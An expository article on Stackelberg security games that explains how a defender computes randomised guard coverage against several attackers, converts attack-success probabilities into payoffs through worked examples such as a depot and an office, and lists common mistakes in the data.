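# Stackelberg Security Games with Several Attackers: Computing the Best Defence from Payoffs and Attack-Success Probabilities

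## The game and what the defender has to compute

A Stackelberg security game is a mathematical model of a defender who has too few guards to protect every place, and of attackers who study the guards' habits before choosing where to strike. Attackers could exploit the gaps in a fixed timetable, so the defender assigns guards at random each day. Guarding every place with equal probability is usually a poor choice, because a passenger terminal and a car park are not worth the same to the defender or to the attackers. Once the defender has put numbers on what each side stands to gain and lose, finding the best probabilities is an optimisation problem.

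Game theorists call the defender the leader, because the defender acts first, and each attacker a follower. A police force or a gang counts as a single player if its members act together. A pure strategy is one definite action, which for the defender means one assignment of guards and for an attacker one place to strike. A mixed strategy, such as the defender's plan, assigns a probability to each pure strategy. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for a player. When outcomes depend on chance, players compare expected payoffs, which are averages weighted by probability. A best response is the action with the highest expected payoff against what the other player is doing.

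### Why the defender moves first

A small game without guards shows the value of moving first. The leader picks a row, the follower picks a column, and each cell lists the leader's payoff and then the follower's.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Bottom | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

If both choose at the same time, the leader plays top because it gives one more than bottom in either column. The follower can work this out and plays left, so the leader gets 2. Top and left form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player could gain by changing strategy alone.

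Now suppose the leader commits to bottom before the follower chooses. The follower's best response is right, and the leader gets 3. The leader accepts the worse row because committing to it leads the follower to choose the column that is better for the leader.

The leader does better still by committing to a mixture. Suppose the leader plays top with probability $p$, and the follower knows $p$ but not the outcome of the draw. Left gives the follower an expected payoff of $p$, and right gives $1-p$. The follower therefore goes right when $p$ is below one half, and the leader earns $4p + 3(1-p) = 3 + p$. This rises with $p$ and reaches 3.5 at one half. Above one half, the follower switches to left and the leader earns $1 + p$, which is at most 2. At exactly one half the follower is indifferent, so the leader earns 3.5 only if the follower goes right. At $p = 0.49$ the follower strictly prefers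 right, and the leader still earns 3.49.

(Some of the security literature, including Paruchuri, Pearce and colleagues (2008), in *Playing Games for Security*, prints this game with 3, 2 in the last cell. The even mix earns 3.5 there too, but it is no longer the best plan: the follower goes right until $p$ reaches two thirds, and the leader can earn about 3.67.)

The leader gains this advantage only if the commitment is binding and the follower can see it. In *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, Conitzer (2016) considers the same game with the leader's payoffs one lower, and observes that just announcing "bottom" achieves nothing. The leader would gain 1 by going back to top whatever the follower did, and the follower knows this and plays left. The leader must also commit to the mixture before the coin is tossed. If the leader tosses the coin first and then commits to the row that comes up,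 the follower sees the result before moving, and the leader gets only 2 or 3. In the same way, attackers may know that a terminal has a dog team on four days out of ten, but they must not know whether today is one of the four.

In practice, the defender's commitment comes from routine. An and Tambe note in *Stackelberg Security Games (SSG)* that a defender protecting airports and similar sites may keep to one mixed strategy for months, which gives a patient attacker time to learn its probabilities. A defender who can commit to a mixed strategy never does worse than under simultaneous play, at least when an indifferent attacker picks the option best for the defender. This is because the defender can always commit to its Nash equilibrium strategy, and the attacker's reply is then at least as good for the defender as in that equilibrium.

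Attackers may not observe the defender's strategy, since surveillance costs money and plain-clothes officers are hard to count. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2011), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, studied this problem for a single attacker who strikes one target. They proved that if a guard who can protect a set of targets can also protect any subset of it, the defender's best commitment is also a Nash equilibrium strategy, so the defender can use the same plan whether or not the attacker is watching. This result fails once an attacker can strike several targets at once. They also point out that commitment requires the attacker to know less, because the defender must know the attacker's payoffs but the attacker needs to know only the defender's probabilities.

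### Targets, guards and coverage

A security game has $n$ targets and a defender with a number of resources, such as guards, patrols or dog teams, that can each protect a target. Unlike in ordinary games, the payoffs of an attack depend only on which target the attacker strikes and whether that target is guarded. Each target $t$ therefore needs just four numbers: the defender's payoffs, $D_t^g$ if the target is guarded and $D_t^u$ if it is not, and the attacker's payoffs, $A_t^g$ and $A_t^u$, in the same two cases. These payoffs account for the chance that an attack succeeds with and without a guard.

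The defender's coverage of target $t$, written $c_t$, is the probability that a guard is there. If a defender with three targets guards the first two on half of the days and the last two on the other half, the coverage is 0.5, 1 and 0.5. The expected payoffs of an attack on $t$ are then

$$D_t(c_t) = c_t D_t^g + (1-c_t) D_t^u, \qquad A_t(c_t) = c_t A_t^g + (1-c_t) A_t^u .$$

*Computing optimal randomized resource allocations for massive security games* (Kiekintveld, Jain, Pita and colleagues, 2009) introduced this compact form. In its example, an attack on a guarded target gives the defender 5 and the attacker −10, while an attack on an unguarded target gives the defender −20 and the attacker 30. At a coverage of 0.4, the defender's expected payoff from an attack is −10 and the attacker's is 14. The attacker expects a loss once coverage exceeds 0.75.

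It is easy to underrate how much the restriction saves. With 100 targets and 10 guards there are about $1.7 \times 10^{13}$ possible assignments, and a general method would need a probability for each. Coverage needs 100 numbers. (Not every list of 100 numbers corresponds to a rota that real guards can work, which matters when guards have routes and shifts.)

Guarding a target always helps the defender and hurts the attacker who strikes it, so $D_t^g > D_t^u$ and $A_t^g < A_t^u$. Their payoffs need not be exact opposites, however. Korzhyk and colleagues give a two-target game in which moving the attack from one target to the other benefits both players. This can happen when the attacker cares about publicity and the defender cares about lives.

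### The best plan against one attacker

Let $C$ be the set of coverage vectors that the guards can produce, and for each $c$ in $C$ let $B(c)$ be the set of the attacker's best responses, the targets where $A_t(c_t)$ is largest. One target is enough for the attacker, because no random choice among targets can beat the best of them. A strong Stackelberg equilibrium is a pair $(c^*, t^*)$, with $t^*$ in $B(c^*)$, such that

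$$D_{t^*}(c^*_{t^*}) = \max_{c \in C} \; \max_{t \in B(c)} D_t(c_t).$$

This is the security-game version of the double maximum in *Pure or Unstable* (Bulinski, White and Nguyen, 2026). The outer maximum is over the defender's plans. The inner maximum is over the targets that are equally good for the attacker, who is assumed to choose the one best for the defender. This assumption guarantees that a best plan exists, but a plan that relies on it can turn out much worse if the attacker chooses a different one of these targets.

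*Stackelberg Security Games* (Sinha, Fang and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with four targets and two guards, each of whom can protect any one target. The table adds the expected payoffs under the equilibrium coverage.

| Target | Defender, guarded / unguarded | Attacker, guarded / unguarded | Coverage | Attacker expects | Defender expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 / −1 | −1 / 1 | 0.50 | 0 | −0.50 |
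| 2 | −1 / −2 | −4 / 2 | 0.33 | 0 | −1.67 |
| 3 | 0 / −3 | −4 / 4 | 0.50 | 0 | −1.50 |
| 4 | −2 / −10 | −5 / 10 | 0.67 | 0 | −4.67 |

All four targets are equally attractive to the attacker, who strikes target 1, and the defender loses 0.5. If the defender guarded target 1 more heavily, an attack there would be worth less than zero to the attacker, who would strike elsewhere unless the defender also added coverage to the other three targets. The defender cannot do that, because the coverages already add up to 2, the most that two guards can supply. If the defender instead guarded each target with probability one half, the attacker would strike target 4 and the defender would lose 6.

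### From duopoly to airport checkpoints

Stackelberg games are named after the German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 described a market in which one firm fixes its output first and the other adjusts. The idea of committing to a mixture comes separately from John von Neumann's work on zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Conitzer notes that in those games the best mixture to commit to is the Nash equilibrium strategy. Von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, worked out in general how the leader's payoffs compare with those of simultaneous play.

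In 2006 Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm showed that a computer can efficiently find the best commitment against one follower with known payoffs, but that the problem becomes NP-hard (roughly, no efficient general method is known) when the follower may be any of several types. Paruchuri and colleagues then built a solver for the harder case, DOBSS, which became the core of ARMOR, a scheduling program for the police at Los Angeles International Airport. Pita, Jain and colleagues report in *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* (2009) that the police had asked for randomised schedules. ARMOR began to place checkpoints on the inbound roads in August 2007 and to assign dog patrols to terminals that November. The game was small by later standards. According to Jain, Pita and colleagues in *Bayesian Stackelberg Games and Their Application for Security* (2008), the police had 784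 possible actions against up to four types of adversary with eight actions each, and the solver took about 80 seconds. Pita and colleagues explain that "optimal" here means that ARMOR makes the best use of a fixed number of officers if the payoffs are right, which is far from perfect security.

The US Federal Air Marshal Service adopted a similar scheduler for flights in 2009, and the Coast Guard, transit police and wildlife rangers have used or tested others since.

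### Several attackers, one plan

Los Angeles already faced more than one kind of adversary, from terrorists to petty criminals. The defender must choose a single set of coverage probabilities for all of them. Every attacker observes these probabilities and picks a target based on its own payoffs.

*Computing the Strategy to Commit to in Polymatrix Games (Extended Version)* (De Nittis, Marchesi and Gatti, 2018) gives an example in which the best plan against one attacker leaves a target exposed to another. One guard patrols an airport, a bank and a church, and two gangs are planning crimes. A successful crime at the three places is worth 8, 4 and 6 to the first gang and 6, 8 and 4 to the second, and a gang that runs into the guard gets nothing. The guard earns 9, 5 or 7 for catching a gang at the airport, bank or church, and zero otherwise. Against the first gang alone, the guard should spend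 54% of the time at the airport, 8% at the bank and 38% at the church. The gang would strike the airport, and the guard would expect about 4.85. But under the same plan the second gang would strike the bank, where the guard rarely is. The guard would expect only 0.38 from that gang, for a total of 5.23.

The guard's best plan against both gangs together puts 35% on the airport, 51% on the bank and 14% on the church. Both gangs then strike the airport (each is indifferent between it and one other place), and the total rises to about 6.32. The guard accepts a much worse result against the first gang, which now gets caught less often, to pull the second gang away from the bank. The guard could not have found this plan by considering either gang's payoffs alone.

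An attack pattern specifies which target each attacker strikes. Three targets and two gangs allow nine patterns, and in general $n$ targets and $k$ attackers allow $n^k$, which makes large games hard to solve. The defender keeps the advantage of commitment as long as the attackers do not affect one another's payoffs, since each still responds only to the defender. This condition matters because von Stengel and Zamir found that most of their conclusions about leadership no longer hold in general games with three or more players.

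"Several attackers" can also mean two things. Both gangs may strike, as above, and poachers in a wildlife park are often active at the same time. Alternatively, only one attacker will appear, and the defender does not know which. This is the Bayesian version, defined for example in *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types* (2026), in which the leader commits to one strategy against a finite set of follower types. When the types have known probabilities, the defender weights the payoff from each by its probability.

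With $w_i$ for the weight of attacker $i$ (1 if every attacker strikes, the probability of appearing if only one does) and $D_{i,t}$ for the defender's expected payoff when attacker $i$ strikes $t$, the task is to choose $c$ in $C$ so as to maximise

$$\sum_i w_i \, D_{i,t_i}(c_{t_i}), \qquad \text{where each } t_i \text{ is a best response of attacker } i \text{ to } c.$$

To do this the defender needs:

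- the targets, the guards, and which assignments of guards are possible;
- for every attacker and target, the chance that an attack succeeds with a guard present and without one, and what success and failure are worth to the attacker and to the defender;
- whether all the attackers strike or only one does, and in that case the probability of each;
- a rule for what an indifferent attacker does.

The output is the coverage of each target (the probability that it is guarded), the attack pattern that results, and the defender's expected payoff. Guards cannot work from a list of probabilities, so the defender also needs a random rota that produces that coverage.

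## Turning attack-success probabilities into payoffs

Security managers rarely know the four payoffs for each target directly. They are more likely to know, for example, that intruders get into an unguarded depot nine times out of ten and a guarded one three times out of ten. Collecting the right figures is harder than converting them into payoffs, which takes a line or two of arithmetic.

Take a single target. Let $u$ be the probability that an attack succeeds when no guard is there, and $p$ the probability that it succeeds when one is. These are the unguarded and guarded success probabilities. Under coverage $c$ the attacker meets a guard with probability $c$ and finds none with probability $1-c$, so the attack succeeds with probability

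$$s(c) = c\,p + (1-c)\,u = u - (u-p)\,c .$$

The difference $u-p$ measures what a guard changes at that target. Now suppose that success is worth $V$ to the attacker and failure $F$. The attacker's expected payoff is

$$s(c)\,V + (1-s(c))\,F = F + (V-F)\,u - (V-F)(u-p)\,c .$$

This is a straight line in $c$, determined by its value without a guard, $A^u = uV + (1-u)F$, and its value with one, $A^g = pV + (1-p)F$. The defender's line has the same form but uses the defender's own values for success and failure. The manager therefore collects six numbers per target (two probabilities, and two values for each side), and the game uses the four payoffs computed from them.

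A guard may arrest the intruder, scare him off or arrive too late, and each outcome may have its own value, but players who compare expected payoffs need only the mean. Korzhyk and colleagues require that a guard help the defender and hurt the attacker. This holds whenever $p < u$, the attacker prefers success to failure, and the defender prefers failure to success. Much of the literature takes the extreme case $u = 1$, $p = 0$, in which attacks on covered targets fail and all others succeed. *Game-Theoretic Malware Detection* (MacQueen and Wright, 2020) introduces the basic security game this way.

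The scale and zero point of an attacker's payoffs are arbitrary. If the defender multiplies all of one attacker's payoffs by ten, or adds three to each, that attacker still strikes the same target. When a failed attack has a payoff of zero, the defender needs to know only the attacker's relative values for the targets.

### The depot and the office

One guard has to protect a depot and an office, and two attackers, A and B, are interested in both.

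| | Depot | Office |
|---|---|---|
| Unguarded success probability | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Guarded success probability | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Value of success to attacker A | 10 | 5 |
| Value of success to attacker B | 4 | 8 |
| Defender's loss from a success | 10 | 6 |

A failed attack gives both the attacker and the defender a payoff of zero. The guard covers the depot with probability $x$ and the office with probability $1-x$. An attack on the depot succeeds with probability $0.9 - 0.6x$, and an attack on the office succeeds with probability $0.8 - 0.6(1-x) = 0.2 + 0.6x$. Multiplying each probability by the values in the table gives six lines.

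| | Attack on the depot | Attack on the office |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker A expects | $9 - 6x$ | $1 + 3x$ |
| Attacker B expects | $3.6 - 2.4x$ | $1.6 + 4.8x$ |
| Defender expects to lose | $9 - 6x$ | $1.2 + 3.6x$ |

The lines can be checked at the ends of the range. At $x = 1$ the guard never leaves the depot, so A expects $0.3 \times 10 = 3$ there and $0.8 \times 5 = 4$ at the office, matching the lines. A successful attack on the depot gives A 10, which equals the defender's loss. A success at the office is worth 5 to A and 8 to B, and the defender loses 6.

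### Why one success probability is not enough

Suppose the manager knows only that 60% of attacks on the depot succeed. At a coverage of one half, the probabilities in the table give this figure, since $0.9 - 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.6$. At that coverage, a depot where every attack succeeds without a guard and 20% succeed with one would give the same figure, as would a depot where the guard makes no difference and $u = p = 0.6$. If the defender now posts the guard there every night, the success probability becomes 0.3 in the first case, 0.2 in the second and 0.6 in the third, so the defender cannot predict the effect of this change from the 60% figure alone.

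Reading the single figure as $u$ and assuming that guards always stop attacks also gives the wrong payoff. A's payoff at the depot would be $6 - 6x$, which is zero under a permanent guard, but A would actually expect 3.

The same point came up in the argument over airport prescreening, which picks out suspicious passengers for closer inspection. Barnett, an MIT operations researcher who worked on a mathematical model of such systems, objected that their supporters stress identifying suspicious passengers but overlook that this does little good unless the inspection can find dangerous items. In the notation used here, more coverage of the right people achieves little where $u - p$ is close to zero.

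### Published models with imperfect guards

The US Coast Guard has used a program called PROTECT to schedule patrols in the port of Boston since April 2011. *PROTECT in the Ports of Boston, New York and Beyond* (Shieh, An and colleagues, 2012) gives every patrol an effectiveness at each target, which is the probability that the patrol's activity there stops an attack, or zero if the patrol does not visit. The defender's payoff is the effectiveness times the reward for stopping the attack, plus the remaining probability times the penalty for failing. With an effectiveness of 0.5, a reward of 150 and a penalty of −50, the payoff is 50. Risk analysts at a contractor set the rewards and penalties based on economic damage, injuries and deaths. Effectiveness is higher when the crew stays longer, because it is more likely to catch an attacker. If a boat visits a target more than once, the model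 counts only the most effective visit.

PROTECT then chooses patrols at random. A target's effective coverage is the average effectiveness of the patrols at that target, weighted by the probability of each patrol. It equals the probability that a patrol is at the target and stops the attack, and the payoffs are linear in it.

In PROTECT, an attack that no patrol meets always succeeds, whereas here one attack in ten on the unguarded depot fails. To reconcile the two conventions, we can use the share of otherwise successful attacks that a guard stops, $1 - p/u$, which is two thirds at the depot and three quarters at the office. A's payoff at the depot is then $9(1 - \tfrac{2}{3}x)$, the same line as before.

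Passenger screening needs more probabilities, because a metal detector that finds a gun may miss an explosive. In *One Size Does Not Fit All*, Brown, Sinha and colleagues (2016) sort passengers into categories by risk level and flight, and send each passenger to a team that uses one or more kinds of equipment. Each team has a separate detection probability for each method of attack. If one team detects a certain explosive with probability 0.6, another detects it with probability 0.1, and each screens half of a category's passengers, then an attacker who poses as a passenger in that category and carries that explosive is detected with probability 0.35. The detection probability is linear in the shares of passengers sent to each team, and the payoffs are linear in the detection probability. The model also allows for several adversary types, each of whom can pose only as passengers in certain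 categories.

MacQueen and Wright apply the idea to computer security, where the targets are software vulnerabilities and the defender can run only a few detection tools at a time. They estimated the tools' detection probabilities from scans of more than 30,000 live malware samples by 86 antivirus tools, none of which detected more than 84% of the vulnerabilities. This has a practical advantage over using incident records, because running each tool on known samples shows directly what it does. Their model allows for many attackers who do not collude, but it gives them all the same payoffs so that one plan is best against every attacker, a shortcut that is not available for attackers as different as A and B.

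### Variants that keep the payoffs linear

The payoffs are linear in coverage if the rota affects an attack only through whether a guard is at the attacked target. This condition holds in more cases than it may seem to.

**Different probabilities for different attackers.** A professional crew may get past a guard who would stop an amateur. In that case each attacker has its own pair $u$, $p$ for each target, and expected payoffs are still linear in $x$. The defender's losses depend on who attacks as well as where. If B succeeded at a guarded depot with probability 0.6 instead of 0.3, B's expected payoff there would be $3.6 - 1.2x$, and the defender's expected loss would be $9 - 3x$ to B but still $9 - 6x$ to A.

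In MacQueen and Wright's model, an attack has a cost whether or not a tool detects it. This cost lowers the attacker's whole payoff line without changing its slope. A penalty for failure also makes the line steeper, because a guard makes the attacker less likely to win the prize and more likely to incur the penalty. If A lost 10 from every failed attack, A's payoffs would be $8 - 12x$ at the depot and $-7 + 9x$ at the office.

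**The option not to attack.** The defender can treat an attacker's choice to stay at home as one more target, where both sides get zero, guarded or not. With the penalty of 10, A's payoffs at both real targets are negative whenever $x$ lies between two thirds and seven ninths (at $x = 0.7$ they are −0.4 and −0.7), so A stays at home. Without the penalty, every attacker in the example always expects at least 1, so the option makes no difference.

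**Several guards on one target.** Korzhyk and colleagues treat a target with two guards as no safer than a target with one, so coverage is a single number. If a second guard does help, the payoff depends on the probability of each number of guards. Suppose each guard at the depot independently stops two thirds of the attacks that reach him. The success probability is then 0.9 with no guard, 0.3 with one and 0.1 with two. Posting one guard every night gives 0.3. Posting two guards on half of the nights and none on the others gives 0.5, with the same average number of guards. The payoff is still linear, but in the probabilities of zero, one and two guards rather than in a single coverage number. *Computing Optimal Security Strategies for Interdependent Assets* (2012) generalises this by letting the defender choose among a finite list of security configurations for each target, each with its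 own cost. It also allows for targets that fail by accident.

**Guards who help from a distance.** A guard at the office may answer an alarm at the depot. In the two-target game, the figure of 0.9 already accounts for this, because a guard who is not at the depot is always at the office. With more sites, the defender needs a success probability for each place the guard might be. Shieh and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by grouping nearby targets into patrol areas, partly because a boat crew can watch several targets at once.

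### Repeated interception and attacks in several steps

The probability that an attack succeeds is not linear in coverage when the attack has to get past the guards more than once. Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2021), in *Learning Attacker's Bounded Rationality Model in Security Games*, study games in which the defender can move units between time steps, and an attack succeeds only if no unit is at the target in any step. They compute the success probability as the product $(1-c_1)(1-c_2)\cdots(1-c_m)$, where $c_j$ is the coverage in step $j$. With two steps and coverage of one half in each, the attack succeeds with probability 0.25.

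The product is correct only if the defender chooses the coverage in each step independently. Suppose instead that a unit stays at the target for both steps on half of the days and stays away for both on the others. Coverage is again one half in each step, but the attack succeeds half of the time, so the coverages alone don't determine the payoff. The payoff becomes linear again if the defender assigns a probability to each complete rota, since the attack has a fixed success probability under each one, but the number of rotas grows very quickly with the number of steps.

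Networks raise the same difficulty. *New Solution Approaches for the Maximum-Reliability Stochastic Network Interdiction Problem* (Towle and Luedtke, 2017) considers a smuggler who crosses a network while the defender places a limited number of sensors on its links. The probability of crossing a link undetected is $r$ without a sensor and a lower $q$ with one, like $u$ and $p$. The probability of getting through is the product over the links on the route. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so finding the smuggler's best route becomes a shortest-path problem. This works only if the defender knows where the smuggler starts and finishes. It also requires that no sensor reduces the chance of crossing to zero, because zero has no logarithm. When the start and finish are uncertain, the defender minimises an average of several such products, which requires more complex methods. The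 paper's simpler formulation pools all cases with the same destination, which is invalid if the crossing probabilities also depend on the starting point.

Intruders in computer networks can also change route during an attack. Tan, Chin and Ling (2026), in *Security Games on Series-Parallel Attack Graphs with Adaptive Attackers*, model an attacker who tries one security control after another, switches route after failures, and gets locked out of a control after too many attempts. The defender decides how long each attempt takes. In one of their examples, the attacker can choose between a slow but certain route and a quick first step that opens up 20 further options, each with a 10% chance of success. An attacker who treats these options as 20 separate routes, each with its own first step, takes the certain route and gets 0.082, while one who sees that a single first step opens all of them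 gets 0.177. A defender who gave each route a fixed success probability would underestimate the second attacker's payoff by more than half.

Repeated attacks on the same set of assets are a milder case. Iqbal, Chappell and Abbott (2026), in *Continuation-Adjusted Full-Support Indifference in a Feedback Stackelberg Attacker-Defender Attrition Game*, study attacks that destroy assets, so each success leaves fewer targets for later. They add the value of future attacks to the payoffs, which makes each stage an ordinary security game with payoffs linear in guard coverage. But the attacker's payoff from attacking an asset can now rise with coverage. This happens when the asset is worth more to the attacker as a target for later attacks than destroyed now, because guarding it makes it more likely to survive.

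### When success depends on spending

Risk analysts have separately developed models in which the defender buys protection instead of assigning guards. *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, 2005) summarises one with two assets and one attacker. As the defender spends more on an asset, the probability that an attack on it succeeds falls by smaller and smaller amounts and never reaches zero. As in the depot-and-office game, a failed attack gives the attacker a payoff of zero, so the attacker compares the assets by value times success probability. The defender does not know the attacker's values and uses a probability distribution over them.

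Bier's defender has no reason to randomise. Suppose an attack succeeds with probability 0.9, 0.3 or 0.1 against no, one or two guards. The first guard lowers this probability by 0.6 and the second by only 0.2, so always posting one guard (0.3) is better than alternating equally between none and two (0.5 on average). Money can be divided between both assets all the time, but a single guard can't, so posting the guard at random gives a point on the straight line between $u$ and $p$.

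With guards, as in the spending model, an asset can be too secure, because attackers turn to something the defender values more. A permanent guard at the depot would send A to the office, where the defender expects to lose 4.8 instead of 3. Bier even says that a defender who cannot improve a weak asset may do better to waste resources than to strengthen a strong one. In the full analysis, Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson (2007) also give the attacker an alternative to attacking, and find that the best allocation does not always move in one direction as that alternative becomes more valuable.

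Kjell Hausken, an economist at the University of Stavanger, makes success depend on what both sides spend. In *Choosing What to Protect When Attacker Resources and Asset Valuations Are Uncertain*, Hausken (2014) uses a contest success function, a formula for the probability of winning a contest given each side's effort. With attack effort $S$ and defence effort $d$ it is

$$\frac{S^m}{S^m + d^m},$$

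where $m$ measures how much effort matters. At $m = 0$ the chance is one half whatever anyone spends. At $m = 1$, an attacker with an effort of 3 succeeds with probability 0.75 against a defence of 1, 0.5 against 3, and 0.25 against 9. An earlier paper, Hausken (2007), in *Protecting Complex Infrastructures Against Strategic Attackers*, sets out a framework for defending an infrastructure against several attackers at once.

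If attackers choose their effort after seeing the defence, $u$ and $p$ are no longer fixed. Zhuang and Bier (2007) found that more defence can make an attacker try harder, to make up for the lower chance of success, or try less hard, because attacking has become less worthwhile. If attackers try harder, a guard achieves less than it would in a test against an attacker of constant effort. A defender can still use the linear model by estimating $p$ at the effort attackers would make against a guarded target and $u$ at the effort they would make against an unguarded one. This is slightly awkward, though, because attackers who know only the coverage have to choose their effort before they know whether the target is guarded.

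Some of these curves can be approximated. *Allocating multiple defensive resources in a zero-sum game setting* (Golany, Goldberg and Rothblum, 2012) lets several kinds of resource differ in effectiveness from site to site, describes the payoffs with piecewise linear functions, and rewrites these in linear form to compute the equilibrium. *Networked Multi-Resource Defense Capabilities in a General Lotto Game* (Shojaeighadikolaei and Paarporn, 2026), a recent paper in the contest tradition, also has a table of effectiveness, which gives each defensive resource a weight against each type of attack. But in that game the defender wins only by matching the attacker on every type, so no fixed pair of probabilities describes a single target.

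### Common mistakes with the data

The easiest mistake is to treat success rates observed under the present defence as unguarded probabilities. Suppose the guard now spends 70% of nights at the depot. The recorded success rate there will be 48%, because $0.9 - 0.6 \times 0.7 = 0.48$. A manager who enters 0.48 as $u$, and then assumes the guard stops two thirds of the attacks he meets, counts the guard twice. The model would predict a success rate of about 26% under the same plan that produced 48%.

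The remedy is to record whether a guard was present at each attack and compute the two rates separately. Without such records, the rates can be estimated from two periods with different coverage. For example, if the guard had spent 20% of nights at the depot in an earlier year and 78% of attacks had succeeded, the line through the two points would give $u = 0.9$ and $p = 0.3$. This assumes that the same kinds of attackers came in both years and used the same methods. They may not have, since attackers choose targets in response to coverage, and a new plan can bring the professional crew to a place where only amateurs were recorded. MacQueen and Wright similarly warn against choosing the set of tools that would have caught the most past attacks, because attackers will move to whatever that set misses.

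Another mistake is to treat detecting an attack as stopping it. If a guard notices 80% of the intruders at the depot and stops half of those he notices, the success probability falls from 0.9 to 0.54. Entering 0.18 would wrongly assume that he stops everyone he notices.

When there are several resources, a target's coverage is sometimes wrongly calculated as an average across them. *Vulnerability and Defence* (Iqbal, Honhaga and colleagues, 2024) has five resources protecting four tanks, and defines a tank's coverage as the average, over the resources, of the probability that each one protects it. If one resource always protects the first tank and the other four are always elsewhere, the first tank is always protected, but the formula gives it a coverage of 0.2. The later paper on attrition by Iqbal and colleagues states that coverage is not an assignment share averaged across resources.

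Finally, the defender's losses are a poor substitute for the attackers' values. Bier notes that a successful attack may be worth more or less to the attacker because of its publicity or cost, and that a famous landmark can be far more attractive than the likely damage suggests. If the defender had assigned its own values, 10 for the depot and 6 for the office, to both attackers, A and B would have had identical lines, and the model would have contained only one attacker.

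## Deciding how the attackers combine and how losses are scored

A and B want different things, so no coverage of the depot is best against both of them. Suppose the guard spends a fraction $x$ of nights there. A strikes the depot as long as $9-6x$ is larger than $1+3x$, which holds until $x$ reaches 8/9. B gives up on the depot much sooner, once $x$ passes 5/18. Between these two values A strikes the depot and B the office. The defender then expects to lose $9-6x$ to A and $1.2+3.6x$ to B, so every extra night at the depot helps against A and hurts against B. (Coverage outside this range makes no sense. Below 5/18 both attackers strike the depot, and each costs the defender more than 7.33. Above 8/9 both strike the office, and each costs more than 4.40. The two ends of the range do better.)

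To choose $x$, the defender must know whether A and B both attack or only one does, and must decide how much a loss to A matters compared with a loss to B.

### One attacker at random, or all of them

Whether one attacker appears at random or all of them strike, the defender has the same best plan if two conditions hold:

- An attacker's payoff depends on the defender's coverage and on that attacker's own target, and not on what the other attackers do.
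- The defender's losses from separate attacks add up.

The proof is short. Fix the coverage $c$, and let $t_i(c)$ be the target that attacker $i$ strikes against it. By the first condition, this target is the same whether $i$ comes alone or with others. If only one attacker appears, and it is attacker $i$ with probability $p_i$, the defender's expected payoff is

$$\sum_i p_i \, D_{i,t_i(c)}(c).$$

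If they all attack, let $n_i$ be the average number of attacks that attacker $i$ makes in a year. By the second condition the year's total is a sum over attacks. The expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, so the defender expects

$$\sum_i n_i \, D_{i,t_i(c)}(c).$$

Let $n$ be the sum of all the $n_i$. The second expression is $n$ times the first, with $p_i = n_i/n$. Multiplying by a fixed positive number does not change which coverage is best, so the two problems have the same solution. Attackers who come on the same night face the same guard, but this does not affect the result, because expectations add whether or not the events are independent.

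For the depot and the office, let $q$ be the probability that the attacker is A, or equally A's share of all attacks. Within the useful range the expected loss per attack is

$$q(9-6x) + (1-q)(1.2+3.6x),$$

which changes by $3.6 - 9.6q$ for each unit of $x$. When $q$ is below 0.375 this is positive, so the defender wants $x$ as low as possible and chooses 5/18. When $q$ is above 0.375 the defender chooses 8/9. The best coverage therefore jumps from 28% to 89% of nights as soon as A accounts for more than three attacks in eight. If A attacks twice a year and B five times, 5/18 is best and the expected yearly loss is 25.67, against 29.33 at 8/9. If each attacks once, 8/9 is best, with a loss of 8.07.

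Howson and Rosenthal (1974), in *Bayesian Equilibria of Finite Two-Person Games with Incomplete Information*, showed that leaderless two-player games in which the players are unsure of each other's payoffs are equivalent to certain polymatrix games, in which each player plays a separate two-player game against each neighbour and adds up the results. De Nittis and colleagues used this equivalence for games with commitment. Each attacker type becomes a follower who plays only against the leader, and everyone expects the same payoff in both games. The conversion works in both directions and takes little computing time, so any method for one problem also solves the other.

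*Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same sum in a learning setting. The number of attackers, their types and the number of targets each can strike change from round to round. The defender's total is the payoff against each kind of attacker multiplied by how many of that kind appear, summed over all kinds. In planning, the defender can replace these counts with their averages over past rounds, which then serve as weights like $n_i$.

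The two versions can also be combined. *Learning to Play Multi-Follower Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (Personnat, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studies several followers who act at the same time, each of an unknown type. It assumes that followers do not affect one another, but the leader's payoff may depend on all their actions jointly. In that case the leader needs a probability for every combination of types, or 59,049 numbers for ten followers with three types each. If the total loss is just the sum of the losses from each follower, the leader needs only the probabilities of each follower's own types, or 30 numbers.

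The loss from two attacks often differs from the sum of the losses each would cause alone. A second burglar finds little in a depot that the first has emptied, and a guard who is chasing one intruder cannot stop another. The defender may also care about the size of the loss on a single night. Suppose A and B attack on the same night, and the guard is at the depot with probability 8/9 and otherwise at the office. Both attacks succeed with probability 0.24 if he is at the depot and 0.18 if he is at the office, or about 0.23 overall. The defender loses 16 if both succeed, but never more than 10 when only one attacker appears. A business that could survive a loss of 10 but not 16 should not treat the two cases as the same, even though the same plan minimises the average loss in both.

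The weights must also stay fixed as the coverage changes. If A came more often when the depot was poorly guarded, $q$ would depend on $x$ and the loss would no longer be linear. The first condition fails when attackers compete for the same loot or coordinate their strikes, and those cases need a different model.

### When it matters who attacks

The equivalence still holds even if the defender loses more to one attacker than to another at the same target. De Nittis and colleagues give two versions of their game with a guard, two gangs and three places. In the version described earlier, the guard earns the same for catching either gang. In the other version, catching the second gang is worth much less.

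| Place | Success is worth, to gang 1 | Success is worth, to gang 2 | Guard earns for catching gang 1 | Guard earns for catching gang 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airport | 8 | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| Bank | 4 | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| Church | 6 | 4 | 7 | 2 |

With the payoffs in the last column, the earlier plan that drew both gangs to the airport earns the guard only 4.22 instead of 6.32. The best plan is now the one designed for the first gang alone, which earns 4.92 even though it leaves the bank to the second gang. Drawing the second gang away from the bank means catching the first gang less often, and that loss outweighs the gain when the second gang is worth only 3 at the airport.

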